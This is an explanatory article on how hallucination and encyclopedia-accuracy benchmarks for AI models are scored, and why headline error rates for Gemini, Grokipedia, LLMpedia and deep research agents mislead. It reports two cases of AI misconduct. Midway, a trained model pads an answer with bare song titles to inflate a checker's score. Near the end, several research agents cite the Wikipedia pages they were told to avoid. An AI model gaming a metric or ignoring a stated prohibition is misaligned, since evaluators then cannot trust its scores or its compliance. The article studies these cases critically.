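Google's models show how much a model can reduce its errors by guessing less. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the original test in late 2025, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, 14 points more than Grok 4. Its hallucination rate was 88 percent, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, which means it gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the remaining questions, or about 41 percent of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)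 reports that Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent on the same version of the test, so it was wrong on about 8 percent of the questions. Argon gave slightly fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro but made about a fifth as many errors.

Whether such a cautious model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. Argon's net score of 42 was almost level with GPT-6 Astra's 43, although Astra answered many more questions correctly. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer canceled two right answers instead, Argon would lead by about 35 to 25. Someone writing an encyclopedia entry might well choose the heavier penalty, because readers may repeat a false date for years but can easily look up a missing one.

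The rates also depend on the set of questions. Argon's rate was 15 percent in September 2026 and 4 percent in October. Between the two tests, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and revising others that were ambiguous or contained errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate changed only from 51 to 50 percent. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so Argon's lower rate does not show that the model improved.

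Headlines tend to omit these conditions. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in its headline, although Carbon came second to Argon on this test. The test covers only short answers from memory, so it does not measure how often Carbon invents a reference or misreads a page it has found.

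### What the FACTS score averages

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a broader set of tests in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests into one "FACTS Score". Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 68.8 percent. The claim that the best model is "wrong about 30 percent of the time" comes from subtracting that score from 100, which leaves 31.2.

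The 68.8 is the plain average of four quite different results.

| Test | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Answer questions using a search tool | 83.8% | 16.2% |
| Parametric | Answer short questions from memory | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| Grounding | Write a long answer that keeps to a given document | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about an image | 46.1% | 53.9% |

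The image test lowers the average considerably. The other three tests average 76.4 percent, and a headline based on them alone would presumably have been "wrong about a quarter of the time".

Some answers also failed that test because they were incomplete, not because they were wrong. To count as accurate, an answer about an image must include the essential facts from a list written by people and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. For Gemini 3 Pro, 57.3 percent of answers contained no contradiction but only 46.1 percent passed both checks, so about 11 percent failed only because they left out essential facts.

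Even a minor contradiction can make an answer fail. One model, asked to describe a mural, covered all four essential facts but failed because it wrote that the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the name appeared in black below it. Cheng and colleagues found that human raters agreed with only 63.4 percent of the contradictions the judge model identified, so the judge probably failed some answers that a person would have passed.

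The memory questions are also unusually hard. The researchers started with subjects that many users ask about, picked the least common of these, and then kept questions that were difficult for a group of freely available models. Every answer is in Wikipedia, but as with SimpleQA, the questions don't represent Wikipedia as a whole.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to give an accurate answer to 31 percent of a deliberately difficult mix of questions, in which images counted for a quarter. "Wrong about 30 percent of the time" was therefore fair arithmetic but a poor description of what a user would encounter. The 16 percent from the search test was more relevant to someone asking a factual question with web search on, though it was still not a rate for everyday questions.

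The average is an even worse guide to some other models. Claude 4.5 Opus had a FACTS Score of 51.3 percent, which is more than 20 points above its score on the memory questions (30.6 percent) and more than 20 points below its score on the search questions (73.2 percent). The two sets contain different questions, so the whole gap between them can't be attributed to search.

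## Whether the statements in a model-written article are true

Unlike a short factual question, an encyclopedia article has no answer key. Researchers instead divide it into statements, gather evidence about its subject, and label each statement as supported, refuted or left undecided by that evidence.

Anyone checking whether an article's statements are true has to gather evidence independently of the article. The pages it cites may themselves be wrong, like the April Fool's story about microscopic bees. Searching for a statement's own words may also return pages that repeat the same mistake. Saeed and Razniewski search only for the subject's name, so that the article can't influence the evidence they check it against.

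Studies that merge "refuted" and "undecided" into "not supported" give only an upper limit on the share of false statements. Keeping the two labels separate gives a lower limit as well. If the evidence confirms *s* of *N* statements and leaves *u* undecided, the share of true statements is between *s* / *N* and (*s* + *u*) / *N*, provided that the evidence and the labels are correct. In the invented bridge article, 36 of 50 statements were confirmed and 11 were undecided, so the share of true statements was between 72 and 94 percent. With the labels merged, the check would show only that the share was at least 72 percent. The actual share was 90 percent.

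### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Most current versions of this procedure are based on FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity for a biography of each. Only Perplexity searched the web. Paid annotators split the biographies into facts and looked up each relevant fact in English Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 facts, and each cost about $4 to check.

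ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent. The other 42 percent includes facts that the annotators never looked up, so it can't all be counted as false. The table leaves out the people about whom a system declined to write, who made up 14 percent of the total for ChatGPT.

| System | Supported (the score) | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
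| Perplexity | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

A fact is irrelevant if it doesn't belong in the biography. Some irrelevant facts follow from an earlier unsupported fact, and Perplexity copied others from search results about something else. Irrelevant facts also lower the score, and they made up more than half of the 28.5 percent that Perplexity lost.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. Individual sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, Perplexity wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, but Wikipedia gives 2020. Seven others were missing from pages where a reader would expect to find them. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's films, but Wikipedia's page on the actress doesn't mention the film, and its page on the film doesn't mention her. Of the remaining ten, five were opinions, three were annotators'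 mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one concerned a point on which Wikipedia contradicts itself.

If those 30 facts are typical, Wikipedia directly contradicted only about 5 percent of what Perplexity wrote. Thirty is a small sample, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 5 and 28.5 percent.

Annotators can easily miss the support for a true statement. They made this mistake with Perplexity's statement that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*. Wikipedia's page about *Românul* includes this fact but its page about Arbore does not, so an annotator who read only the page about Arbore would have missed it.

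ChatGPT's average also depends on which people are chosen. Its score fell from 80 percent for those who appear most often in training data to 16 percent for the rarest. All three systems were less accurate toward the end of a biography, probably because the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, appear most often in other texts. Perplexity's citations did not indicate whether a sentence was accurate, since 36.0 percent of its supported sentences had one, compared with 37.6 percent of its unsupported sentences.

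Min and colleagues automated the check so they could test more models at lower cost. One model splits the text into facts, and another compares each fact with passages from Wikipedia. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the score given by human checkers. They ran it on biographies written by 12 models and by people, and the human-written ones scored well above those from every model. But the human-written biographies came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, so a check against Wikipedia was bound to favor them.

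### Web evidence and bare song titles

SAFE, a later method from 2024, checks statements against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore, from the same year, also searches the web, but it skips statements that can't be checked, such as opinions. VeriFastScore, from 2025, saves time by having one model extract and judge all the statements in a single pass.

Checking statements against Wikipedia instead of the web can change a score by as much as switching models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several methods for making models more accurate, and checks the biographies a second time against Wikipedia alone. In that second check, scores dropped by about twenty points for methods that produce long answers. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the statements that the web supported, while the web supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did. The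 ranking of the methods also changed, with FactGRPO and FLAME scoring below the unmodified model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia.

A model can also exploit the way a checker picks out statements. In an answer about the singer Mindy Smith, the model trained with FactGRPO included a list of her songs, and VeriScore counted each bare title as a supported statement. This raised the model's score, although the list tells the reader very little.

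### An encyclopedia written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski applied the procedure to LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written only from models' memory. They started GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model proposed section headings, wrote the article, and marked the names in it that might deserve their own articles. After filtering out duplicates and general terms such as "inventor", it wrote about the remaining names, then about the names in those articles, and so on.

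GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote about 120,000 from the same starting point. Smaller sets on three historical topics bring the total to about 1.3 million. The models were instructed to leave out references, so the articles have no citations to check.

The check covered 2,010 subjects and 20,092 statements, according to Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper from September 2026, which presents the encyclopedia's website. A judge model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten statements from each article and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. For subjects that Wikipedia lacks, it used web pages, mainly from 133 sites that the researchers had rated for quality, such as Britannica, Reuters and the Library of Congress. The researchers excluded social media, AI answer engines and Wikipedia from this web evidence.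 They validated the judge against human annotations and FActScore, and acknowledge that some errors remain.

Ten statements are a small part of an article. If GPT-5-mini's articles contain as many facts per word as ChatGPT's biographies did, a 700-word article contains about 160 facts.

### The same data as 68 percent and 98 percent

For a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence confirmed 68.4 percent of the statements, contradicted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent undecided. (The shares add up to 100.1 because of rounding.) Saeed and Razniewski's formulas turn these numbers into two very different accuracy rates:

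- true rate = *s* / *N* = 68.4 percent
- precision = *s* / (*s* + *r*) = 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2) = 98.3 percent

The published precision is slightly lower, 97.1 percent, because it is the average of the precision of each article. An article with one confirmed statement, one contradicted statement and eight undecided ones has a precision of 50 percent, and it counts as much in the average as an article with ten confirmed statements.

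The evidence contradicted about one statement in 80. If the judge's labels are right, between 68 and 99 percent of the statements are true. A checker with only two labels would have reported almost 32 percent as not supported, which could easily have become the headline "wrong 32 percent of the time".

More evidence can narrow that range. GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics yielded ten statements. Wikipedia confirmed four and left six undecided, and web pages confirmed five of those six. The added evidence therefore raises the article's true rate from 40 to 90 percent, while its precision stays at 100 percent. Other undecided statements may be fabrications that no source mentions. Saeed and Razniewski write that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination.

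They summarize the result by saying the model's "dominant failure is silence, not error". The wording is misleading, because the model made a specific statement and it was Wikipedia that had nothing on the point.

The same issue affects Saeed and Razniewski's comparison with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which leading models score above 90 percent. They attribute the gap of more than 21 points between MMLU and the true rate to the test's fixed questions, which cover only what the testers thought to ask. That may explain part of the gap, but every MMLU question has a known answer, whereas a statement counts as a failure in the true rate whenever Wikipedia doesn't mention it. If only known errors counted, the articles would have an error rate of 1.2 percent, which is lower than the models' error rate on MMLU.

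### Subjects farther from the starting point

As the model moved away from Vannevar Bush, it reached more obscure subjects, and the evidence ran out much faster than the errors increased.

| GPT-5-mini's articles | Confirmed | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, on Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
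| Not on Wikipedia, checked on the web | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Distance also helps explain why a trial of the same setup gave a true rate of 89.5 percent. GPT-5-mini wrote 5,000 articles in the trial, and Saeed and Razniewski checked 500 of them. In the full encyclopedia, about 2,400 subjects are within two links of Vannevar Bush, another 41,000 are three links away, and the remaining 96 percent are at least four links away. A run that stops at 5,000 articles should therefore hardly get past the third link. The trial mostly covered subjects that Wikipedia describes well.

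In the same trial, the model's true rate rose from 89.5 to 93.0 percent when it first drew up a fact sheet about the subject. When it reasoned more before writing, the rate fell to 84.6 percent and the share of contradicted statements rose from 4.5 to 8.2 percent. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that longer reasoning adds speculative details.

Wikipedia has no article on about 43 percent of the subjects that GPT-5-mini chose. Web evidence confirmed 57.6 percent of the statements about these subjects, excluding the 28 percent of subjects for which the search found no usable page. The articles on the excluded subjects are probably the least accurate. The researchers warn that the model-written encyclopedia may include subjects that don't exist, and a search for an invented person would find no usable page. If every statement about the excluded subjects counted as undecided, the confirmed share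 would be about 41 percent.

Each model also had a higher true rate on subjects that all three had chosen than on a sample from its own encyclopedia. The rates were 88.6 and 78.6 percent for GPT-5-mini, 85.8 and 77.6 percent for DeepSeek, and 79.1 and 64.5 percent for Llama. Only 7.3 percent of all the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, so a comparison on shared subjects covers a small and relatively well-known part of what the models wrote.

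### When the refuted statements became undecided

An earlier version of the LLMpedia paper, still in circulation, gives quite different results. In it, GPT-5-mini had a true rate of 74.7 percent, and the evidence contradicted 9.8 percent of its statements, eight times the share in the revised version.

| GPT-5-mini's articles | Contradicted, earlier | Contradicted, revised | Undecided, earlier | Undecided, revised |
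|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, on Wikipedia | 9.8% | 1.2% | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| Three links from the start | 7.0% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 19.1% |
| Not on Wikipedia | 11.9% | 0.6% | 24.9% | 41.8% |

The encyclopedia grew from about 740,000 to a million GPT-5-mini articles between the two versions, and most of the new articles were many links from the starting point. That could explain some of the rise in undecided statements, but not why contradictions almost disappeared, because in the earlier version they became more common with distance. Contradictions also fell from 7.0 to 0.6 percent among articles exactly three links from the start, where Wikipedia covered about 84 percent of the subjects in both versions. Most likely, the judging became stricter about what counts as a contradiction, so many statements moved from "refuted" to "undecided".

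The share of statements rated true fell only about six points, from 74.7 percent in the earlier version to 68.4 percent in the revised one, but the share rated wrong fell from one in ten to one in 80. The trial's 89.5 percent is fairer to compare with 74.7 than with 68.4, because its shares of contradicted and undecided statements (4.5 and 6.0 percent) are closer to those in the earlier results.

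Even people find it hard to tell a refuted statement from an undecided one. Suppose Wikipedia's article on a politician lists four books and a model names a fifth. A checker who assumes the list is complete will call the statement refuted, while a more cautious one will call it undecided. Min and colleagues faced the same choice with Julia Faye's films and classed the missing film as a contradiction.

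### Grokipedia against an encyclopedia from memory

The best-known encyclopedia written by a model is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI put online on October 27, 2025. Musk said his team told the company's chatbot, Grok, to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, correct mistakes and add context (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*).

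*What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that many Grokipedia articles closely match Wikipedia's, with some passages copied exactly, while others differ notably in content and tone. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have many more citations, some of them to conversations with Grok. The study compares text and sources but does not check individual statements, a task left to later work.

Saeed and Razniewski did check individual statements. They took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles that also existed on Grokipedia, and had GPT-5-mini write about the same subjects from memory. The judge again extracted up to ten statements from each article. In the revised results, the evidence confirmed 79.1 percent of Grokipedia's statements and contradicted 1.8 percent. For GPT-5-mini, it confirmed 86.0 percent and contradicted 0.8 percent.

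Grokipedia did much worse in the earlier version. Wikipedia confirmed 70.0 percent of its statements and contradicted 20.3 percent, compared with 8.4 percent of GPT-5-mini's. The claim that a fifth of Grokipedia is false relies on those older labels. GPT-5-mini had a higher true rate in both versions, but its lead shrank from 14 points to 7.

Surprisingly, GPT-5-mini, a small model working without sources, did better than Grokipedia, which could copy from Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that Grokipedia often mixes up people who share a name. They found one article that blends three men called Martin Schmidt and another that combines a politician with a basketball player. A system that searches the web is prone to this mistake because a search for a name returns pages about everyone who has it. Models recall facts about famous subjects best, so GPT-5-mini's lead on the most-edited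 articles may not extend to obscure ones.

Wikipedia is also an awkward standard for judging Grokipedia, which is meant to correct it. If Grok had fixed a mistake in a Wikipedia article, the judge would have marked the correction as refuted. The researchers therefore ran a second check against other websites. In the earlier version, this lowered Grokipedia's share of contradicted statements from 20.3 to 15.5 percent, still more than twice GPT-5-mini's 7.2 percent.

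Rates per statement understate the difference for someone reading a whole article. Grokipedia's articles in this test averaged 7,245 words, more than three times GPT-5-mini's average of 2,016. Grokipedia's share of false statements was also more than twice as high, so if the ten statements are typical of the rest, each of its articles would contain about eight times as many false statements.

Musk considers Wikipedia too liberal, but none of these rates measures bias. Saeed and Razniewski had their three models write about the same topics from left-leaning, conservative and neutral points of view. The wording changed considerably. In articles on Dutch colonization, the left-leaning versions used more terms such as "exploitation", and the conservative ones more terms such as "development". For the same model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points between any two versions.

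### Checks by journalists

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, published Tuquero's review two weeks after Grokipedia went online. Tuquero compared Grokipedia articles on science, music and other subjects with their Wikipedia counterparts. Where the text differed, the new material often had no citation, had one that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Grokipedia's article on Monday matched Wikipedia's almost word for word but omitted all 22 references. Tuquero reported examples of these faults but no error rate.

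Most of the examples concern whether the cited source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Grokipedia wrote that the father of the Canadian singer Feist died in May 2021, and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs. A page from 2017 can't support that date, but the date may be right. The review also contained an error. Tuquero had written that Grokipedia was wrong to say that the physics prize is traditionally the first presented at the Nobel ceremony. Grokipedia was right, and PolitiFact withdrew the point in December 2025.

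A year later, PolitiFact's founder checked Grokipedia's article about himself. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in the 5,600 words on his career in journalism. In seven of them, Grok seemed to have made up a detail, such as an award from Manhattan College. Less than a quarter of the errors would therefore count as "hallucinations" in the narrow sense of invented details.

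A second Grokipedia article states that Adair spent 19 years in minor league baseball, confusing him with a player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. Adair found too many errors in the article to count.

The subject of a biography can check statements that no published source would settle. Adair knows whether he won an award, so he can call a statement false where GPT-4.1-nano would have to leave it undecided. But because his count relies on his own knowledge, nobody else can easily repeat it. It also covers only one article, which he picked because it was about him, so it can't establish an error rate for Grokipedia's hundreds of thousands of others. Adair had also founded the site that published the earlier critical review.

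His count still helps in judging the larger study. If the article has as many statements per word as ChatGPT's biographies, its 5,600 words contain about 1,260 statements, and the 32 errors he counted are 2.5 percent of them. The true share is probably higher because the article is very repetitive, explaining PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, for example. If only half of the statements were distinct, the share would be about 5 percent. Both estimates are much closer to the revised 1.8 percent than to the earlier 20.3 percent, which would have meant more than 250 errors.

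Adair says Wikipedia's 700-word article on him has no errors. At Grokipedia's rate of one error every 175 words, that article would have four, so the greater length of Grokipedia's article doesn't fully explain its errors.

But Adair also criticizes Wikipedia's article about him, saying it dwells on trivial events in his career, plays down larger ones and includes no criticism of his work. He argues that Grokipedia adds context that Wikipedia often lacks, because AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and that it can bring balance to articles that need it. Although he would give Grok's writing a D in one of his courses, he recommends that Wikipedia's overworked editors consider using AI to find such material.

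## How much of a Wikipedia article a model-written one contains

Adair complained mostly about what Wikipedia's article on him left out. Checking an article's statements can't reveal such omissions. To measure them, researchers need a list of what the article should contain, which they usually take from a Wikipedia article written by people.

### STORM and the FreshWiki articles

In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented STORM, a program that researches a subject and writes a full article with citations. It first reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related subjects and lists several points of view an editor might take on the topic. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner might ask about transport and the budget. The language model then plays both an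 editor who asks questions from each point of view and an expert who answers them from web pages. STORM turns these conversations into an outline and writes the article section by section.

To test STORM, the researchers built FreshWiki, a collection of good Wikipedia articles that editors had worked on heavily between February 2022 and September 2023. They chose recent articles because a model might remember older ones from training. They used 100 of the articles, each under 3,000 words, and excluded the original article from STORM's search results.

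Mistral 7B, a small model used as a judge, found that citations supported 84.8 percent of STORM's sentences, and put citation precision at 85.2 percent. The search engines that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 51.5 and 74.5 percent on these measures, but people judged those answers. When one of STORM's developers read the sentences the model had marked unsupported in ten articles, some turned out to have support. The most common real fault was an inference that the source didn't justify. For example, STORM described religion as the most important part of life in Lahaina, Hawaii, and cited a page on Hawaiian religion that doesn't mention the town.

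A high citation score doesn't rule out obvious errors. STORM's sample article on the drummer Taylor Hawkins lists his sister Heather among his "two younger siblings", then calls her his "older sister" two paragraphs later, with a citation for each statement.

To measure coverage, Shao and colleagues calculated the share of people, places, organizations and other named things in the human-written article that also appeared in the model's. STORM's articles contained 14.1 percent of these names, compared with 5.1 percent when GPT-4 wrote without doing any research. Yet a judge model gave STORM's articles an average of 4.88 out of 5 for coverage. Experienced Wikipedia editors gave 20 of the articles an average of 4 out of 7, which on their scale means covering most of the main aspects.

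An article can therefore seem reasonably complete while containing only one in seven of the names in the human-written version. Counting names can also overrate an article that names something but says little about it. STORM's article on LK-99, a supposed superconductor, named a physicist who had studied the material in a computer simulation, but one editor complained that the article said too little about the analysis.

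### One hundred new Good Articles

The Wiki Live Challenge, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, compares facts instead of names. It uses Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which another editor has reviewed and found to be well written, verifiable, neutral, stable and broad in coverage.

The researchers started with every Wikipedia article created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, and found 304 that had become Good Articles. They excluded simple lists, ranked the rest by their number of references and the depth of their structure, and kept 100 in 15 categories. These pages are unusually detailed, so the results may not apply to an average Wikipedia article. The pages were too new for most models to have seen in training, although a model could have learned many of the same facts from other sources.

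The researchers told eleven deep research systems not to use Wikipedia and collected their articles on these subjects between December 15 and 19, 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, then split the human-written and machine-written articles into facts. The human-written articles averaged 70 facts each in the agriculture, food and drink category and 224 in the warfare category.

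Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether the machine-written article confirmed each fact from Wikipedia, contradicted it or did neither. If an article confirms *c* facts, contradicts *k* and leaves out *m*, then

coverage = *c* / (*c* + *k* + *m*)

Missing and contradicted facts both score zero, so leaving out the invented railway bridge's opening date lowers an article's score as much as getting it wrong, although only a wrong date misleads readers.

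The researchers also measured "Reference Accuracy", the share of statements that their cited pages support. Their two conflict rates are the share of statements that contradict Wikipedia's article and the share that contradict the sources they cite.

| System | Coverage | Reference Accuracy | Conflict with Wikipedia | Conflict with cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 30.8% | 41.7% | 7.8% | 4.6% |
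| Perplexity Deep Research | 29.2% | 28.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.8% | 67.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.1% | 57.4% | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| Doubao Deep Research | 23.0% | 37.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 22.7% | Not measured | 9.9% | Not measured |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 22.2% | 61.4% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 67.6% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
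| Grok Deep Search | 20.7% | 60.6% | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 7.3% | 24.7% | 2.9% |
| Deep Researcher | 5.6% | Not measured | 10.0% | Not measured |

Nine of the eleven systems covered between 20.7 and 30.8 percent of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. Deep Researcher, an open-source system, often stopped after a few searches and left its article incomplete. LangChain, an open-source framework that can turn different models into research agents, covered three times as many facts with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.1. Tongyi and Deep Researcher have no scores for sources because they often failed to format their citations properly.

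### What "factual accuracy" means here

Wang and colleagues describe coverage as "factual accuracy" relative to Wikipedia, which is easy to misread. They based their tests on Wikipedia's criteria for Good Articles and put coverage under verifiability, together with Reference Accuracy. Both measures use the same kind of fact check. The judge model looks for a statement from the machine-written article in the cited page to measure Reference Accuracy, and for a fact from Wikipedia in the machine-written article to measure coverage.

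A score of 25 percent therefore means that the model's article contains a quarter of the facts in Wikipedia's, not that a quarter of its statements are true. Calling the articles "20 to 30 percent accurate" would be misleading, because for ten of the eleven systems, only 8 to 11 percent of statements contradicted Wikipedia. Suppose a Wikipedia article contains 150 facts, and a model's article covers 29 percent of them and makes 200 statements, 8 percent of which contradict Wikipedia. About 106 of Wikipedia's facts would score zero, but only 16 of the model's statements would contradict Wikipedia. Even if each of those contradicted a different fact, the other 90 facts would be missing from the model's article.

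Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts many of the statements in these articles, so it would be equally wrong to subtract the conflict rate from 100 and call the articles about 90 percent accurate. Estimating accuracy requires checking the model's own statements, as Saeed and Razniewski did when they confirmed 68.4 percent and found 1.2 percent contradicted.

### Broader than Wikipedia, with 29 percent of its facts

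The same study has a second measure of coverage, which gives a very different impression. Wang and colleagues turned Wikipedia's guidelines into 39 criteria for writing, eight of them about breadth. For each criterion, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the machine-written article with Wikipedia's and chose the better one.

Gemini 3 Pro's articles contained only 29 percent of Wikipedia's facts, but they won 67 percent of comparisons with Wikipedia on breadth and 58 percent overall. LangChain with GPT-5 won 60 percent on breadth and 54 percent overall. The other nine systems lost most of their overall comparisons.

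These results may be consistent with the low coverage scores. Wikipedia's breadth criterion requires an article to address the main aspects of its topic without unnecessary detail. A shorter selection of facts can meet that standard, and a reviewer might prefer it. The fact list, by contrast, includes every detail that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted from the human article, whether or not a reader would miss it.

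The judge model might also rate machine-written text too generously, a possibility Shao and colleagues raise about their own ratings. To test the writing judge, Wang and colleagues had people with doctoral-level training apply the 39 criteria to ten pairs of articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same winner as the human raters in 83.6 percent of the 390 comparisons, while random guessing would have matched about half.

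That check doesn't cover the figures in the table, because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the facts and judged coverage, support and conflicts. The researchers report no human check of its decisions. A systematic mistake, such as treating paraphrased facts as missing, would lower every system's coverage.

### Three percent contradicted, 28 percent supported

The pages Perplexity cited confirmed 28.3 percent of its statements (its Reference Accuracy) and contradicted 3.0 percent. If both percentages refer to the same set of statements, the pages neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 69 percent.

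Many of these could result from how the program assigns citations. When a statement has no citation directly after it, the extraction model assigns it the next citation in the text. Suppose a paragraph about the bridge makes five statements and ends with a link to a newspaper report that supports only the last one. The program would check all five against that report, so the paragraph's Reference Accuracy would be 20 percent and its conflict rate zero. If the report were behind a paywall, both rates would be zero.

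Wang and colleagues suspect that Perplexity cites only some of the pages it uses, which would leave many statements with the wrong page or no supporting page. They also mention paywalls and inconsistently placed citations. They treat Reference Accuracy as a supplementary measure of how much a reader can verify, not a definitive test of whether a system relied on its sources.

The score also depends on the test. OpenAI's deep research agent had a Reference Accuracy of 57.4 percent here, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports 78 percent citation accuracy for the same agent on DeepResearch Bench, which sets different tasks.

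Missing citations can make the conflict rate look better than it should, because a page can't contradict a statement it doesn't mention. One way to correct for this is to leave out the undecided statements, as Saeed and Razniewski do when they calculate precision. This gives a conflict rate of about 10 percent for Perplexity, or 3.0 / (28.3 + 3.0), and about 4 percent for LangChain with GPT-5, which cited nearly everything.

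The correction makes the most difference for LangChain with GPT-4.1. It had the lowest conflict rate with its sources, 2.9 percent, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it kept to what it had retrieved. But its cited pages confirmed only 7.3 percent of its statements. Of the statements that the pages either confirmed or contradicted, about 29 percent were contradicted, the highest share of any system. That is much closer to its 24.7 percent conflict rate with Wikipedia, and suggests that it was inaccurate.

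### Parasitic ants

Wang and colleagues show which facts each system covered in one article, about ants that parasitize other ants' colonies. Every system covered the general definitions. The systems did well on sections such as "Methods", but poorly on "Defense" and on "Phylogeny", which deals with how the species are related. None supplied the precise figures, such as the numbers of genes.

Leaving out a gene count doesn't make an article inaccurate, and many readers wouldn't notice. Someone who wants to know what a parasitic ant is would probably find the answer in all eleven articles, but a biology student comparing the genomes of parasitic and ordinary ants would find them much less useful.

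The coverage score doesn't reflect the differences between these readers because it counts every fact equally. Suppose Wikipedia used three facts to define a parasitic ant and 30 to describe its genetics. An article with only the definition would cover 9 percent of these facts and one with only the genetics would cover 91 percent, but a newcomer would learn more from the first.

Omitting specialized details is a real weakness. Readers are least able to fill in these details from general knowledge, and finding them in the research literature is much of the work of writing a good encyclopedia article. The systems were told to do research, so it is fair to count their failure to find these details against them, as long as the missing facts aren't called errors.

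### Agents that cited the page they were told to avoid

A system could get a high coverage score by reading the Wikipedia article it was supposed to match. Wang and colleagues prohibited this, but several systems did it anyway and cited the page. It was the source for 33.8 percent of Perplexity's statements, 23.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's and 14.7 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The rate was below 5 percent for each of the other six systems measured.

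The researchers removed these statements before calculating coverage, which probably made some scores lower than the finished articles' actual coverage. They removed a third of Perplexity's statements, many of which must have matched Wikipedia, so its full article would have contained more than 29 percent of Wikipedia's facts.

But the filter removes only statements that cite the page. An agent could read Wikipedia's article, follow its references, and cite the original newspaper reports instead. The three systems that cited the prohibited page most often also had the three highest coverage scores, even after the researchers removed the statements that cited it. The other six systems in the main group covered 20.7 to 25.1 percent. The three leaders may have learned from Wikipedia which facts to look for, or they may have searched more thoroughly.

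Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of how web searches can inflate test scores, Google's deep research product shows only the web addresses it visited and summaries of what it retrieved.

Wang and colleagues cite Perplexity as evidence that access to Wikipedia doesn't guarantee an accurate article. Perplexity's coverage score can't show this, because they had removed the statements that cited Wikipedia. A newer test, which let models search a copy of Wikipedia, provides better evidence.

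### Scores of up to 57 percent in 2026

The systems in the Wiki Live Challenge are a year old by December 2026. Wang and colleagues planned to keep updating the test, but there seems to be no published run with newer systems. The closest substitute is *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 deep research agents on facts taken from Wikipedia. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 57.0 percent.

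Most of the apparent near-doubling in coverage since Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.8 percent comes from the change of test. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 25.1 percent in the Wiki Live Challenge and 49.5 percent in the newer test. Claude's lead of 7.6 points over o3 on the same questions is a better indication of progress.

Huang and colleagues began with 48 Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as the Cunard Line and the Bandung Conference, and followed links from each to related articles. A model then grouped the related articles into 144 research tasks, each covering ten directions a report could take. It wrote a question for each task and turned every link into a requirement that the report explain how the two linked subjects are connected. Each task has about 306 of these requirements, which are not shown to the agent.

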